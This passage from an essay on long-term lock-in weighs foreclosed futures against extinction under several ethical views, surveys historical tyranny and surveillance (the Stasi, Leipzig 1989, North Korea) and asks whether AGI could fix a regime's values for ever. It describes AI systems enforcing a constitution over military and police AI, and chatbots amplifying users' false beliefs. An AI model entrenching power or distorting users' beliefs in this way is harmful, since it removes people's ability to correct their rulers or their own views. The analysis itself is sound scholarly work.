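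This model also delays changes in values without stopping them. The lag stays constant, so values go on changing as fast as conditions do. If α is 0.5 and conditions change once, suddenly, the gap takes about 80 steps to halve instead of 14, but it keeps shrinking. The false beliefs in Qiu and colleagues' model could also be corrected. If people came to trust the chatbot so little that the feedback no longer amplified itself, their inflated confidence would fade and their beliefs would come to match the evidence.

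If the assistant instead never updated its picture of the user (λ = 0), then with α at 0.5 the user's values would move only about 9% of the way towards those that suit the new conditions. They would stay there for as long as the assistant remained unchanged and the user kept listening to it.

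## Foreclosed futures and the comparison with extinction

A society could also lock in a future without slavery, false creeds or misery. In one hypothetical case, ten billion people live on Earth under a world government that they elect. They are healthy, prosperous and free to say what they like. But the government's founding charter bans any research that might extend human life much beyond 90 years or carry people beyond the solar system, and nobody ever manages to repeal the ban. Humanity lives this way until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and then dies out. These people have a foreclosed future, meaning that a better course of history was once attainable and no longer is.

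Bostrom would class the charter world as permanent stagnation. One participant in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, an online discussion of how to define such terms, remarks that people normally count getting stuck without further progress as an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people lead good lives.

People could also foreclose a better future while technology kept advancing. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how humanity might divide up other star systems. If settlers may keep whatever they reach first, a handful of people could own nearly everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can hardly trade it, much of space will go to people who have no use for it. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which other people would consider an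 enormous waste. The first wave of settlement could claim almost all the resources that anyone from Earth will ever reach, so people might not get a second chance to divide them better.

### Whom a foreclosed future harms

The people alive when the charter takes effect may lose something, such as treatments that would have let them live to 150. Victims are much harder to identify among later generations. These generations are better off than almost everyone in history. They are worse off than the people who would have lived without the charter, but those would have been different people. Which child a couple conceives depends on the exact timing, and a change as large as the charter would alter who met whom and when they had children. After a few generations, nobody alive would have existed without the charter, so nobody could complain that it had shortened their life. The planters' contented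 workers raised the same non-identity problem.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous, concluded that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. This principle counts against the charter if the alternative is a different ten billion people who live well for centuries. It doesn't apply to the division of space, where the number of people who ever live could vary enormously. To compare those futures, or any future with extinction, we need a view about how much it matters that people come to exist.

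### A scale from extinction to the best future

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best attainable future is worth 100. Moorhouse and MacAskill define such values using gambles. A future is worth 10 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. They use "the best future" to mean one that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, and "extinction" to mean that no morally valuable successor replaces us.

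If the best possible future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, then extinction is a loss of 100 relative to the best future. A locked-in future worth 10 is a loss of 90, or 90% as much, and one worth less than 0 is worse than extinction. But the best future probably would not have happened even without extinction or lock-in. The table compares the losses if the open future was worth 100 and if it was worth only 30 on average.

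| Outcome | Worth | Loss if the open future was worth 100 | Loss if it was worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Comfortable lock-in | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| Lock-in of a terrible tyranny | −20 | 120 | 50 |

If the open future is worth 30, the comfortable lock-in loses two-thirds as much as extinction does, instead of 90% as much. If the open future is worth only 8, the lock-in would be a slight gain. The tyranny becomes worse relative to extinction as the value assigned to the open future falls. It loses 1.2 times as much as extinction in the third column and about 1.7 times as much in the fourth.

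One contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best must be barren or hollow. Such a future might be wonderful by present standards and score badly only because the best future is so much better.

### How the ethics changes the comparison

On the total view in population ethics, the value of a future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the size of the population matters enormously. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The charter world, confined to one planet, would have a value of almost exactly zero on that scale. Someone who holds the total view must therefore regard a future limited to ten billion people living happily for hundreds of millions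 of years as a loss practically as great as extinction.

Many people will take this as a reason to reject the total view. They might say instead that value has a ceiling, so beyond some point a larger civilisation is hardly any better. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free, with no wars and a restored natural world. For illustration, they give it 80 on our scale if value has a low ceiling and 0.01 if it has none.

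Others think an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some critical level. If that level is 50, someone with a wellbeing of 60 adds 10 and someone at 40 subtracts 10. On this view, a locked-in world where everyone was at 40 would be worse than extinction, even though everyone in it was glad to be alive.

On person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. A war that killed everyone would be terrible for the eight billion people now alive, but it would not harm the people who were never born. The charter would deprive the living of some extra years and harm none of their distant descendants, so it would be far less bad than the war. On a strict version of this view, a tyranny's later subjects would also have no complaint, as long as their lives were worth living. However, many people who hold person-affecting views add that it is bad to create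 someone whose life is worse than nothing, but that there is no matching reason to create happy people. They would consider a tyranny that kept producing lives of torment much worse than extinction.

Some try to explain why extinction would be bad, without appealing to unborn people, by arguing that it would waste the sacrifices past generations made for later ones. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that this argument still assumes, without support, that people can benefit from being brought into existence. If the argument works, it counts much more against extinction than against the charter, whose citizens would go on enjoying what their ancestors built.

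Giving priority to suffering changes the comparison again. For someone who cares only about suffering, a painless extinction is the best possible outcome, and the charter world is slightly worse because its people still get toothache and lose their parents. But this person might prefer the charter to an open future in which settlers could spread suffering to other stars. A less extreme view counts suffering more heavily than happiness. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. Consider a locked-in world with 100 units of happiness and 15 of suffering. With equal weights it is worth 85 units. It is worth 40 if suffering counts four times as much, and −50 if it counts ten times as much, which would make it worse than extinction.

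Suffering also has no obvious limit. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine a solar system full of beings who live very long lives in agony. Making this population ten times larger seems about ten times worse, but making a wonderful society ten times larger seems far less than ten times better. If there is a low limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad, the worst futures outweigh everything else. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that a 1 in 10²² chance of the worst possible future would be enough to make humanity's survival bad on average.

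Somebody who is unsure which of these views is right can't just average the values they assign, because the views have no common unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two gambles. The cautious one offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold one offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on every view, the cautious gamble is much better and the bold one is worse than certain extinction. If the views are instead compared in pairs, based on where each pair seems to agree, the bold gamble is much better.

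### The case that most surviving futures fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a nearly ideal future is a narrow target that humanity is unlikely to hit without aiming at it. They point out that people of very different convictions see the present world as deeply flawed. Many religious believers think most people follow the wrong faith, opponents of abortion object to the more than 70 million abortions performed each year, and socialists object to extreme inequality. These people can't all be right, but if any of them is, a society can be rich and advanced and still lose much of its potential value.

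Common-sense utopia might have such flaws too. Its people might own conscious digital beings and treat them as software. If they gave those beings votes instead, the digital population could grow until it controlled everything, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. They might also fill the world with blissful machines in the mistaken belief that only happiness matters. Many of these errors would be hard to notice because everyone would be content.

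A single flaw could ruin a future if the future's value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six factors scored from 0 to 1. Five score between 0.87 and 0.99 and the sixth scores 0.03, so the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.021. They also model a future with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth (1/2)⁵, or about 3% of the maximum, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 3.4%.

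This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Averaging the five factors instead of multiplying them would make the average future worth 50%. The factors also might not be independent, since a society that thinks carefully about one moral question may think carefully about others. If all five always had the same score, multiplying them would still give a higher average of 1/6, or about 17%. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how a splendid future could lose most of its value than for estimating how often that would happen.

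The more general argument is that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy. If value has no ceiling, people would have to use nearly all the resources they can reach in almost exactly the best way. If value has a low ceiling, and bads count separately from goods on a similar scale, a civilisation could fill all 10²² stars within reach and still achieve less than half the possible value because one star's worth of its resources went to bad ends. A view that subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling is easier to satisfy. But on that view, when vast goods and bads cancel out, adding one happy solar system could lift a future from as bad as extinction to nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible.

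They acknowledge that their conclusion also has a strange implication. If many wonderful futures are worth less than 60 on our scale, a gamble with a 60% chance of a nearly ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of one of those wonderful futures. They add that it could still be wrong to take this gamble with other people's lives. Anyone who is sure that the guaranteed wonderful future is better has to reject part of the argument, most likely the idea that value keeps growing with size.

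A narrow target does not make success unlikely if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes. Later generations might agree on what is best, or trade with one another so that each group gets most of what it values. MacAskill still thinks we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best, even if we survive. To show how much is at stake, he combines this estimate with an 80% chance of survival. Raising that chance to 100% would gain 20% × 10, or 2 points on our scale. Making every surviving future ideal would gain 80% × 90, or 72 points. MacAskill doesn't conclude that improving the future deserves 36 times as much effort, because he thinks it is probably harder than preventing extinction. But he suggests places to start, such as reducing the risk that a few people gain most of the power.

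If he is right about how poor the average future would be, comfortable lock-in is a smaller loss than it first appears. A locked-in future worth 10 is no worse on average than an open future whose average value is also 10. It loses only the option value of doing better, which depends on whether people would have used their freedom well. A tyranny worth less than 0 is still worse than extinction, however poor the alternatives are.

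### Whether avoiding catastrophe should be the only aim

Under Bostrom's proposed "maxipok" rule, people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, including future generations, should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* (2026), a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, objects that this treats nearly all futures as either almost worthless or almost ideal.

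MacAskill and Assadi's main example is a world where terrorists could soon make weapons that kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The effect of an action that changes P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ is

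(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

If K₀ is 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 point through greater safety and subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 points through worse government, a net loss of 4 points. Someone who followed maxipok would still support it, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom defends his view by arguing that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time, so smaller differences would disappear. MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups may divide up space and keep different values. If only the best use of resources is worth much, and a group committed to that use controls 30% of space, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. A slightly larger share would make it slightly better. MacAskill and Assadi instead propose attending to any decision that could change the expected value of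 the future by at least 0.1%.

A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* points out that Bostrom called maxipok "a rule of thumb", so the paper refutes a stronger claim than he made. That is fair, and the rule works well for dangers such as asteroids, where protection has few political side effects, but it is much less reliable when preventing extinction requires concentrating power. Maxipok also puts every existential catastrophe in one category, so it doesn't distinguish a comfortable lock-in worth 10 from extinction, worth 0, or a tyranny worth −500. Suppose a policy replaces a 2% risk of extinction with a 1% risk of that tyranny, and the future is otherwise worth 60. The policy makes an OK outcome more likely, but it reduces the expected value of the future from 58.8 to 54.4.

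### If something else takes humanity's place

Extinction is permanent for humanity, but it may not leave our part of the universe empty for ever. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill estimates that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would have a more than 50% chance of building a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that nobody would replace us. If the replacements would on average be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is then worth about 75% less than it would be if nobody could replace us.

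A permanent regime would leave much less room for a replacement than extinction would, because the regime would still exist. Suppose an open human future is worth 40 on average. With a 75% chance of an equally good replacement, extinction leaves an expected value of 30, a loss of 10. A regime that spread through space and locked in a future worth 10 would lose 30, three times as much. On the total view, even the charter world would be worse than extinction. It would leave an expected value of about 20, compared with 30 after extinction, because its people would prevent another species from taking over the Earth, although aliens might still settle the rest of space.

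These figures depend heavily on the two guesses. As far as anyone knows, a species capable of building a technological civilisation has evolved only once on Earth, and nobody has detected aliens. If each chance were 10% instead of 50%, extinction would lose about 32, slightly more than the regime that spread through space would. MacAskill himself notes that the events most likely to destroy intelligent life here could also make the planet hard for any successor to live on. A replacement also would not compensate the people who died, or satisfy anyone who values humanity in particular rather than civilisation in general.

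### Whose ideals set the scale

All of these comparisons require someone to decide what the best future is. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that researchers who define existential catastrophe by lost value build in the ideals of one small group. They call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say its followers want to maximise total wellbeing, hope that technology will turn humans into something better, and put the distant future first. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal life on Earth without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They report that even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism.

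Ord's definition looks more neutral because it refers to humanity's "potential" without specifying what that is. He hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. They also think that vague words hide values that researchers should state openly. They fear that a small group could in practice persuade governments to accept dangerous remedies, such as worldwide surveillance, for the sake of a future that most people never chose. They would separate the scientific study of extinction from the ethical question of which societies are worth having, and let a much wider public help decide which risks to take.

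The best reply is that people with different values can use the same scale. Someone who admires a sustainable life on Earth can give the billion quiet years a score of 95 and so not count them as a catastrophe, but might count an irreversible rush to settle the galaxy as one. *Remarks about longtermism*, a forum post answering a different critic, similarly argues that technological utopianism is only one strand of concern for the long-term future. Separating science from ethics does not remove the need for values, because deciding how much to sacrifice to prevent extinction requires a judgement about how bad it would be. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden. They also concede that there may be futures almost nobody would want, and suggest that it would be easier to begin by identifying dystopias that most moral theories reject.

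This reply is a much stronger defence of the claim that a permanent tyranny could be as bad as extinction than of the same claim about the charter world, which depends on a contested idea of what people are missing. MacAskill responds to such disagreements by proposing that we aim for "viatopia", a state in which society can still guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Most people could support this while unsure who is right, but it is not neutral between all ideals, because some include permanence. For example, someone who wants most of the cosmos left untouched for ever would not want later generations to be free to settle it.

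## What earlier surveillance and weapons could make permanent

Writers predicted permanent tyranny decades before anyone connected it with AI. Their predictions help test the second premise of the argument about AI, that earlier technologies always left some way to bring down a tyranny. If people in the 1940s had similar reasons for thinking that radio and the atomic bomb had made tyranny permanent, and they were wrong, their error is some reason to doubt the same fear about AI.

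### Predictions before AI

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, Orwell argued that ordinary people have a chance against the state when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, and that despotism tends to follow when it is expensive or hard to make. Muskets had made the American and French revolutions possible, but only three or four countries could afford the atomic bomb. Orwell expected two or three super-states to acquire it, tacitly agree never to use it on one another, and threaten everyone else with it. Because these states could not conquer each other and their subjects could not revolt, he found it hard to see what could upset the balance except slow changes in population. He thought the result might be an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

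Seven months later, Orwell argued almost the opposite in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), his reply to an American writer who had predicted that a new class of managers would run the world through three great super-states. Burnham had called Germany's conquests of 1940 "irreversible" and expected Russia to break apart. By the winter of 1944 he thought Russia was about to conquer all of Eurasia. Orwell noticed that Burnham always predicted more of whatever was happening at the time, and blamed this on a worship of power that makes the current winner look invincible.

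Orwell also thought a slave empire would not endure, because dictatorships are prone to enormous mistakes, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated. Caplan also thinks dictatorships are prone to such mistakes, but Orwell blamed them on the powerlessness of public opinion. He predicted that the Russian regime would either democratise or perish.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was less confident that slavery had become unstable. In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), he pointed out that most civilised societies had kept slaves or serfs, and he saw nothing in human nature to stop such a system from lasting. A modern dictatorship could control schools, printing paper, broadcasting and food. No revolution could succeed without support from part of the armed forces, and the government could keep soldiers loyal by paying them better than workers, which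 would cost less the poorer the workers became. But Russell expected dictatorships to fall behind free countries in military technology, because they persecute scientists and treat new ideas as heresy. He concluded that dictatorship would not last "unless (but this proviso is important) it can become world-wide".

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argues that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including people not yet born. Every generation shapes the next and partly rebels against the one before. If one generation learned to give its descendants whatever character it chose, through selective breeding and scientific education, all later generations would be weaker than it was, however advanced the machines they inherited. Lewis thought the people doing the choosing would have set aside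 traditional morality, leaving only their own impulses to guide them.

Orwell's first essay was right that a few nuclear-armed powers would dominate the world and avoid using the bomb on one another, but wrong about their subjects. Most European colonies became independent over the next thirty years, and guerrillas in Vietnam and Afghanistan outlasted nuclear-armed superpowers. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) adds that he did not foresee what would happen when one of the super-states collapsed. His second essay was more accurate, since the Soviet regime began to democratise and then perished, although this took 45 years and he had given no date.

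Russell had no doubt that, if peace lasted for 15 years, Soviet military technology would be markedly inferior to the West's. Within ten years of that prediction, the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb and put the first satellite and the first man into orbit. Russell was right that it had wrecked its genetics by enforcing Trofim Lysenko's theories, but it called off a similar campaign against physics in 1949, apparently because it needed the physicists to build the atomic bomb. A dictatorship can therefore spare the sciences it most needs from such campaigns, although the Soviet Union later fell far behind in computing.

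Russell also predicted that, once the techniques of persuasion were perfected, any government that had run the schools for a generation could control its subjects without armies or policemen. East Germany's Communists ran the schools for forty years, and many of those who marched against them in 1989 had attended no others. Lewis's fear has not been tested in the same way, because nobody has yet had a method of shaping character that the next generation could not undo.

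### Broadcasting, punch cards and wiretaps

A government that controlled every transmitter could address the whole country and keep its opponents off the air, which made revolt harder to organise. Orwell thought radio had become a way of insulating nations from each other. But radio waves cross borders, and many Germans listened to the BBC even after the Nazis made listening to foreign stations a crime in 1939. The Soviet Union jammed Western stations for much of the Cold War, yet its news agency prepared confidential summaries of foreign news for senior officials, who needed to know what was happening abroad. Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime is in more danger when such officials lose faith in it than when anyone else does.

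Punch cards let clerks sort a whole population by machine. Germany's 1939 census asked about Jewish grandparents, and an IBM subsidiary supplied the machines that processed the results. Such records make it much harder for a minority to hide. They are less useful against a plot by army officers, because a card can record someone's ancestry or occupation but not their intentions.

The records also depended on the people who kept them. Historians often credit René Carmille, who ran the French statistical service during the German occupation, with obstructing the use of his punch cards to trace Jews. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau. In Amsterdam, resistance members set fire to the population registry in 1943 and destroyed some of its records.

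Wiretaps can reveal intentions, so they are more useful against conspiracies, but somebody has to listen. Listening to an hour of conversation a day from each of East Germany's 16.4 million people would have taken about two million listeners working eight hours a day, more than twenty times the number of people its secret police employed. The police therefore had to choose their targets in advance and could easily miss a plot among people they had no reason to suspect.

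Democracies used the same tools. Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, cites research showing that Western agencies confiscated more than 109 million items of mail in West Germany between 1955 and 1972, and monitored over five million telephone calls in 1955 alone. This violated the country's constitution, but West Germans could still vote their government out. Surveillance strengthens a tyranny only if people are also willing to arrest, dismiss or shoot those it identifies.

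### The Stasi

East Germany had both the surveillance and the people to act on it. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012) reports that its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers by 1989. The Stasi had one employee for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. The historian Katja Hoyer puts the Gestapo at around one officer per 10,000. Counting informers, about one East German in 60 was working for the Stasi. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports an estimate that 620,000 people informed for it over its lifetime, mostly out of political conviction.

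The Stasi opened mail, tapped telephones and secretly searched homes. Its central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans, and some people's files ran to more than a hundred volumes. The Stasi used this information to break up opposition groups, sometimes without imprisoning anyone. Officers might have a critic fired, or demoralise people until they gave up politics.

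Jedlitschka thinks the crucial source of the Stasi's power was the myth that it was everywhere. People could not tell who was an informer, so they behaved as though anyone might be, and the Stasi intimidated far more people than it could watch. Because its power depended so much on this belief, it could shrink very quickly if people saw others defy the Stasi and go unpunished.

The Stasi knew a great deal about its declared opponents. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. It had no comparable way to tell how many ordinary citizens would join a protest, and most citizens did not know whether they would join one either. Four months after the regime fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. The New York Review of Books reports that 5% said yes, 18% said they had expected one but not so soon,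 and 76% said they had been totally surprised.

The economist Timur Kuran explains this by how much each person's decision to protest depends on how many others are protesting. Suppose a town has ten people. One will protest alone, two will join once two others are protesting, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine others. At first only one person protests. If one of the two people who need two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that person joins, then the other does, and eventually all ten are protesting. An informer who knew everyone's opinions would have noticed almost no change in them before the protest grew.

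The New York Review of Books objects that such a theory can explain any outcome after the fact. That is a fair objection to using the theory to predict revolutions, but the theory does explain why a secret police force with excellent files could be caught unprepared.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

By the autumn of 1989, thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria. In Leipzig, people who attended Monday prayers for peace at the Church of St Nicholas had begun marching through the city afterwards. To stop the march on 9 October, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals prepared for casualties. People had reason to expect a massacre. The Chinese army had killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more, while crushing protests in Beijing that June, and East Germany's parliament had endorsed the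 crackdown.

About 70,000 people marched. Loudspeakers across the city broadcast an appeal for calm from six local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three party officials. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, called Berlin for instructions and reached Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, who promised to call back. Krenz had not called when the march began, and Hackenberg told the forces to hold back unless attacked. Krenz later called and approved the decision. Two activists had filmed the crowd from a church tower, and West German television, which most East Germans could receive, showed their footage the next evening.

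Nobody ordered the soldiers to fire. Some militiamen had refused to serve, and the commanders could not be sure what the others would do against so large a crowd. The leadership in Berlin was also old and divided. Erich Honecker, the 77-year-old party leader, had recently been seriously ill, and his colleagues removed him nine days later. Soviet tanks had put down an East German uprising in 1953, but this time Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks.

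The Stasi stayed loyal until very late. Spiekermann describes officers who felt alienated from a party that was unwilling and unable to crush the opposition, but who had not turned against the system. The regime had the information and weapons it needed, but its leaders would not order a massacre and were not certain their men would carry one out. Citizens occupied the first Stasi building, in Erfurt, on 4 December, according to the BStU, the archive that took over the Stasi's files. A crowd stormed the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990.

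The killings in Beijing four months before the Leipzig march show why it is risky to draw too much from this case. China's rulers also depended on people who could refuse, but too few did to prevent the killings. Xu Qinxian, the general in command of China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in.

### Whether Communist regimes could change

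Ten years earlier, the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick (1979) argued in *Dictatorships and Double Standards* that traditional dictatorships sometimes become democracies but no Communist dictatorship ever had. Traditional rulers leave families, religion and customs largely alone, she wrote, so a society under them can gradually learn to govern itself. She concluded that the century's history gave "no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform themselves".

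Her comparisons between particular countries were mostly right. She thought Brazil, Argentina and Chile were more likely to democratise than Cuba, Taiwan more likely than China, and South Korea more likely than North Korea. By 1996, all five countries she rated more likely were democracies, and none of the three Communist ones had become one. She also thought Zaire more likely than Angola, but neither became a democracy.

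Kirkpatrick's general claim failed in 1989. The political theorist Shlomo Avineri (1991) called her "totally misguided", because internal forces had brought down nearly every Communist regime in eastern Europe. The American Interest's *Why We Need Totalitarianism* (2015) judges her more right than wrong. After the Soviet collapse, Kirkpatrick accepted in an interview for the Acton Institute's *Toward Humane Governance* that the Soviet system had evolved into "a totally different form". She also predicted that Fidel Castro's government in Cuba could not last long, but Castro stayed in power until 2006 and his party still ruled after his death.

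Kirkpatrick had good evidence that Communist regimes were harder to change, but much weaker evidence that they could not change at all. There had been no exception by 1979, but most of the regimes in eastern Europe depended on the same Soviet army, which had intervened in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once that army stopped intervening, those regimes fell within months of one another. Avineri therefore exaggerates when he attributes their fall to internal forces.

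Avineri suggests that Communism was vulnerable because it promised emancipation but delivered repression, so people could use its own ideals against it. Nazism lacked this weakness because the domination it delivered was what it had promised. If he is right, a tyranny that was open about its aims might last longer than the Soviet Union did. But North Korea's regime, which has survived, betrayed its ideals at least as much as East Germany's, which fell, so hypocrisy alone cannot explain which regimes fell.

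One opponent of Communism admitted in Partisan Review (1991) that its opponents, too, had thought Communist governments stronger, and their peoples more docile, than they were. Orwell found a similar mistake in Burnham, and anyone who now predicts a permanent tyranny could be repeating it. That people once overestimated one kind of regime is a reason for caution, but it does not show that every kind will fall.

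### The American nuclear monopoly

Between July 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. A few days after Hiroshima, in *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), Russell considered whether Americans might use this temporary advantage to impose disarmament on everyone else. He thought any war this required would be short, but doubted that Washington would do it. He continued to believe that a stable scientific society needed a world government with a monopoly of armed force, and his 1952 book lists this as the first of four conditions. Another is that power should be spread as widely as such a government allows. He wanted this safeguard because he thought a worldwide dictatorship was the only kind that might last.

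America did not use its nuclear monopoly to build a world empire, partly because it lacked the means. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army in Europe was far larger than the forces facing it. Governing a conquered world would also have taken millions of soldiers, and American soldiers wanted to go home. In January 1946 thousands demonstrated in Manila and other cities to protest slow discharges. The monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed details of its design to Soviet intelligence, which probably ended the monopoly a year or two early.

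These four years are a weak test of what a government could achieve with a monopoly on a decisive weapon, because the Americans never tried to conquer the world. A government with Hitler's aims and several hundred bombs might have done so. It would still have needed crews to drop them, scientists who kept its secrets, and an army of occupation.

Once other countries had nuclear weapons, the weapons gave their rulers good protection against foreign invasion. Nobody has invaded a nuclear-armed state to overthrow its government, which is one reason North Korea wanted the weapons. But a ruler cannot easily use them against protesters, rivals within the government or a successor with different ideas. The Soviet Union broke up despite having tens of thousands of warheads.

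### Whether people were always the weak point

All these systems relied on people who could refuse, tire, defect or die. Xu refused to lead his troops, Fuchs passed on secrets, and Honecker's age and illness weakened his government in the weeks when it most needed to act. The second premise, that none of the earlier technologies freed rulers from this dependence, is correct. But even when rulers depend on people who could refuse, enough of them may never do so.

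North Korea is the best evidence that earlier methods of control may be enough to make a regime permanent. Its government sorts citizens by their family's supposed loyalty, organises households into neighbourhood units that report on their members, and has long required radios that receive only official stations. Stalin would have recognised most of these methods. With them, the regime survived the loss of Soviet aid and a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps many more. Someone who thinks AI would make only a difference of degree can reasonably argue that the regime already has what it needs to stay in power.

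One reason North Korea's regime may not be permanent is that the country is not fully isolated. People smuggle in South Korean films on memory sticks, and since 2020 the government has threatened to execute those who distribute them, which suggests it considers the films dangerous. The country also depends on trade with China, and the regime depends on guards and officials who could one day act together against it, though so far they have not.

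The other gap in the premise is that no regime has used the old technologies without foreign rivals. Russell firmly believed that if the Nazis had won the war and gained world supremacy, they would have bred a class of workers so submissive that revolt became as unthinkable as a rebellion of sheep. If he and Caplan are right, radio, informers and a loyal army might have been enough for a permanent tyranny once no free country remained. The decisive change would then be the loss of rivals, and AI would matter mainly as a way to eliminate them.

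A world government with a human army would still have been vulnerable to its own generals. Russell mentions the late Roman Empire, where any successful general might make himself emperor, so emperors had a motive to kill good generals. In the year 69, Rome had four emperors in turn during a civil war, and slavery in the empire continued under all of them. Human disloyalty can therefore bring down one ruler after another, even without foreign enemies, but it does not necessarily free anyone else.

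## Whether AI could hold values fixed

Rulers have had two ways to pass on their aims, through instructions or through heirs. Instructions can stay the same for centuries, but they don't cover situations their author never foresaw. Heirs can deal with new situations, but they may want something else from the start (the succession problem) or come to want it gradually (value drift). The third premise of the argument about AI is that AI could remove every cause of a tyranny's fall. It could remove succession and drift, the argument goes, because an AI system could keep its aims as fixed as a written text and still use judgement as an heir would. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the most detailed case for this.

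### Storing a mind instead of a text

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that religions and constitutions can last for centuries partly because people can copy their founding texts unchanged. But people can read an unchanged text in new ways. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, yet the Supreme Court decided only in 2005 that this rules out executing people for crimes committed before they were 18. Nobody can ask the authors whether they would have agreed. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point about the Bible, whose authors recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to work out their views on dilemmas created by new technology.

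A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before emulations, so they mostly discuss AI systems built for the purpose. Such a system could question a regime's founders at length about difficult cases, and keep a huge record of their lives to predict what they would have thought about later ones. Its goal could be narrow, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, or broad, such as always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

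In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use AGI to preserve a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it authority over military and police AI, and store copies of it in several places. Because the working systems would change as they learned, the government would sometimes reload the original to check that the newer versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

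### Keeping the copies identical

A digital mind is a long string of ones and zeros, and a cosmic ray or a failing part can flip any of them. The simplest protection is to store several copies of each digit and trust the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.001%, and each additional pair of copies makes an error at least 25 times less likely.

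Errors would still build up unless the computer regularly reset every copy of each digit to the value most copies held. Suppose the mind takes up a petabyte, or 8 million billion binary digits, and each stored digit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. After a billion years, a single copy would be noise. With three copies of each digit and a daily reset, about 2 million digits would be wrong after the same period. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong digit would be 1 in 10,000. Engineers also have error-correcting codes that need less extra storage.

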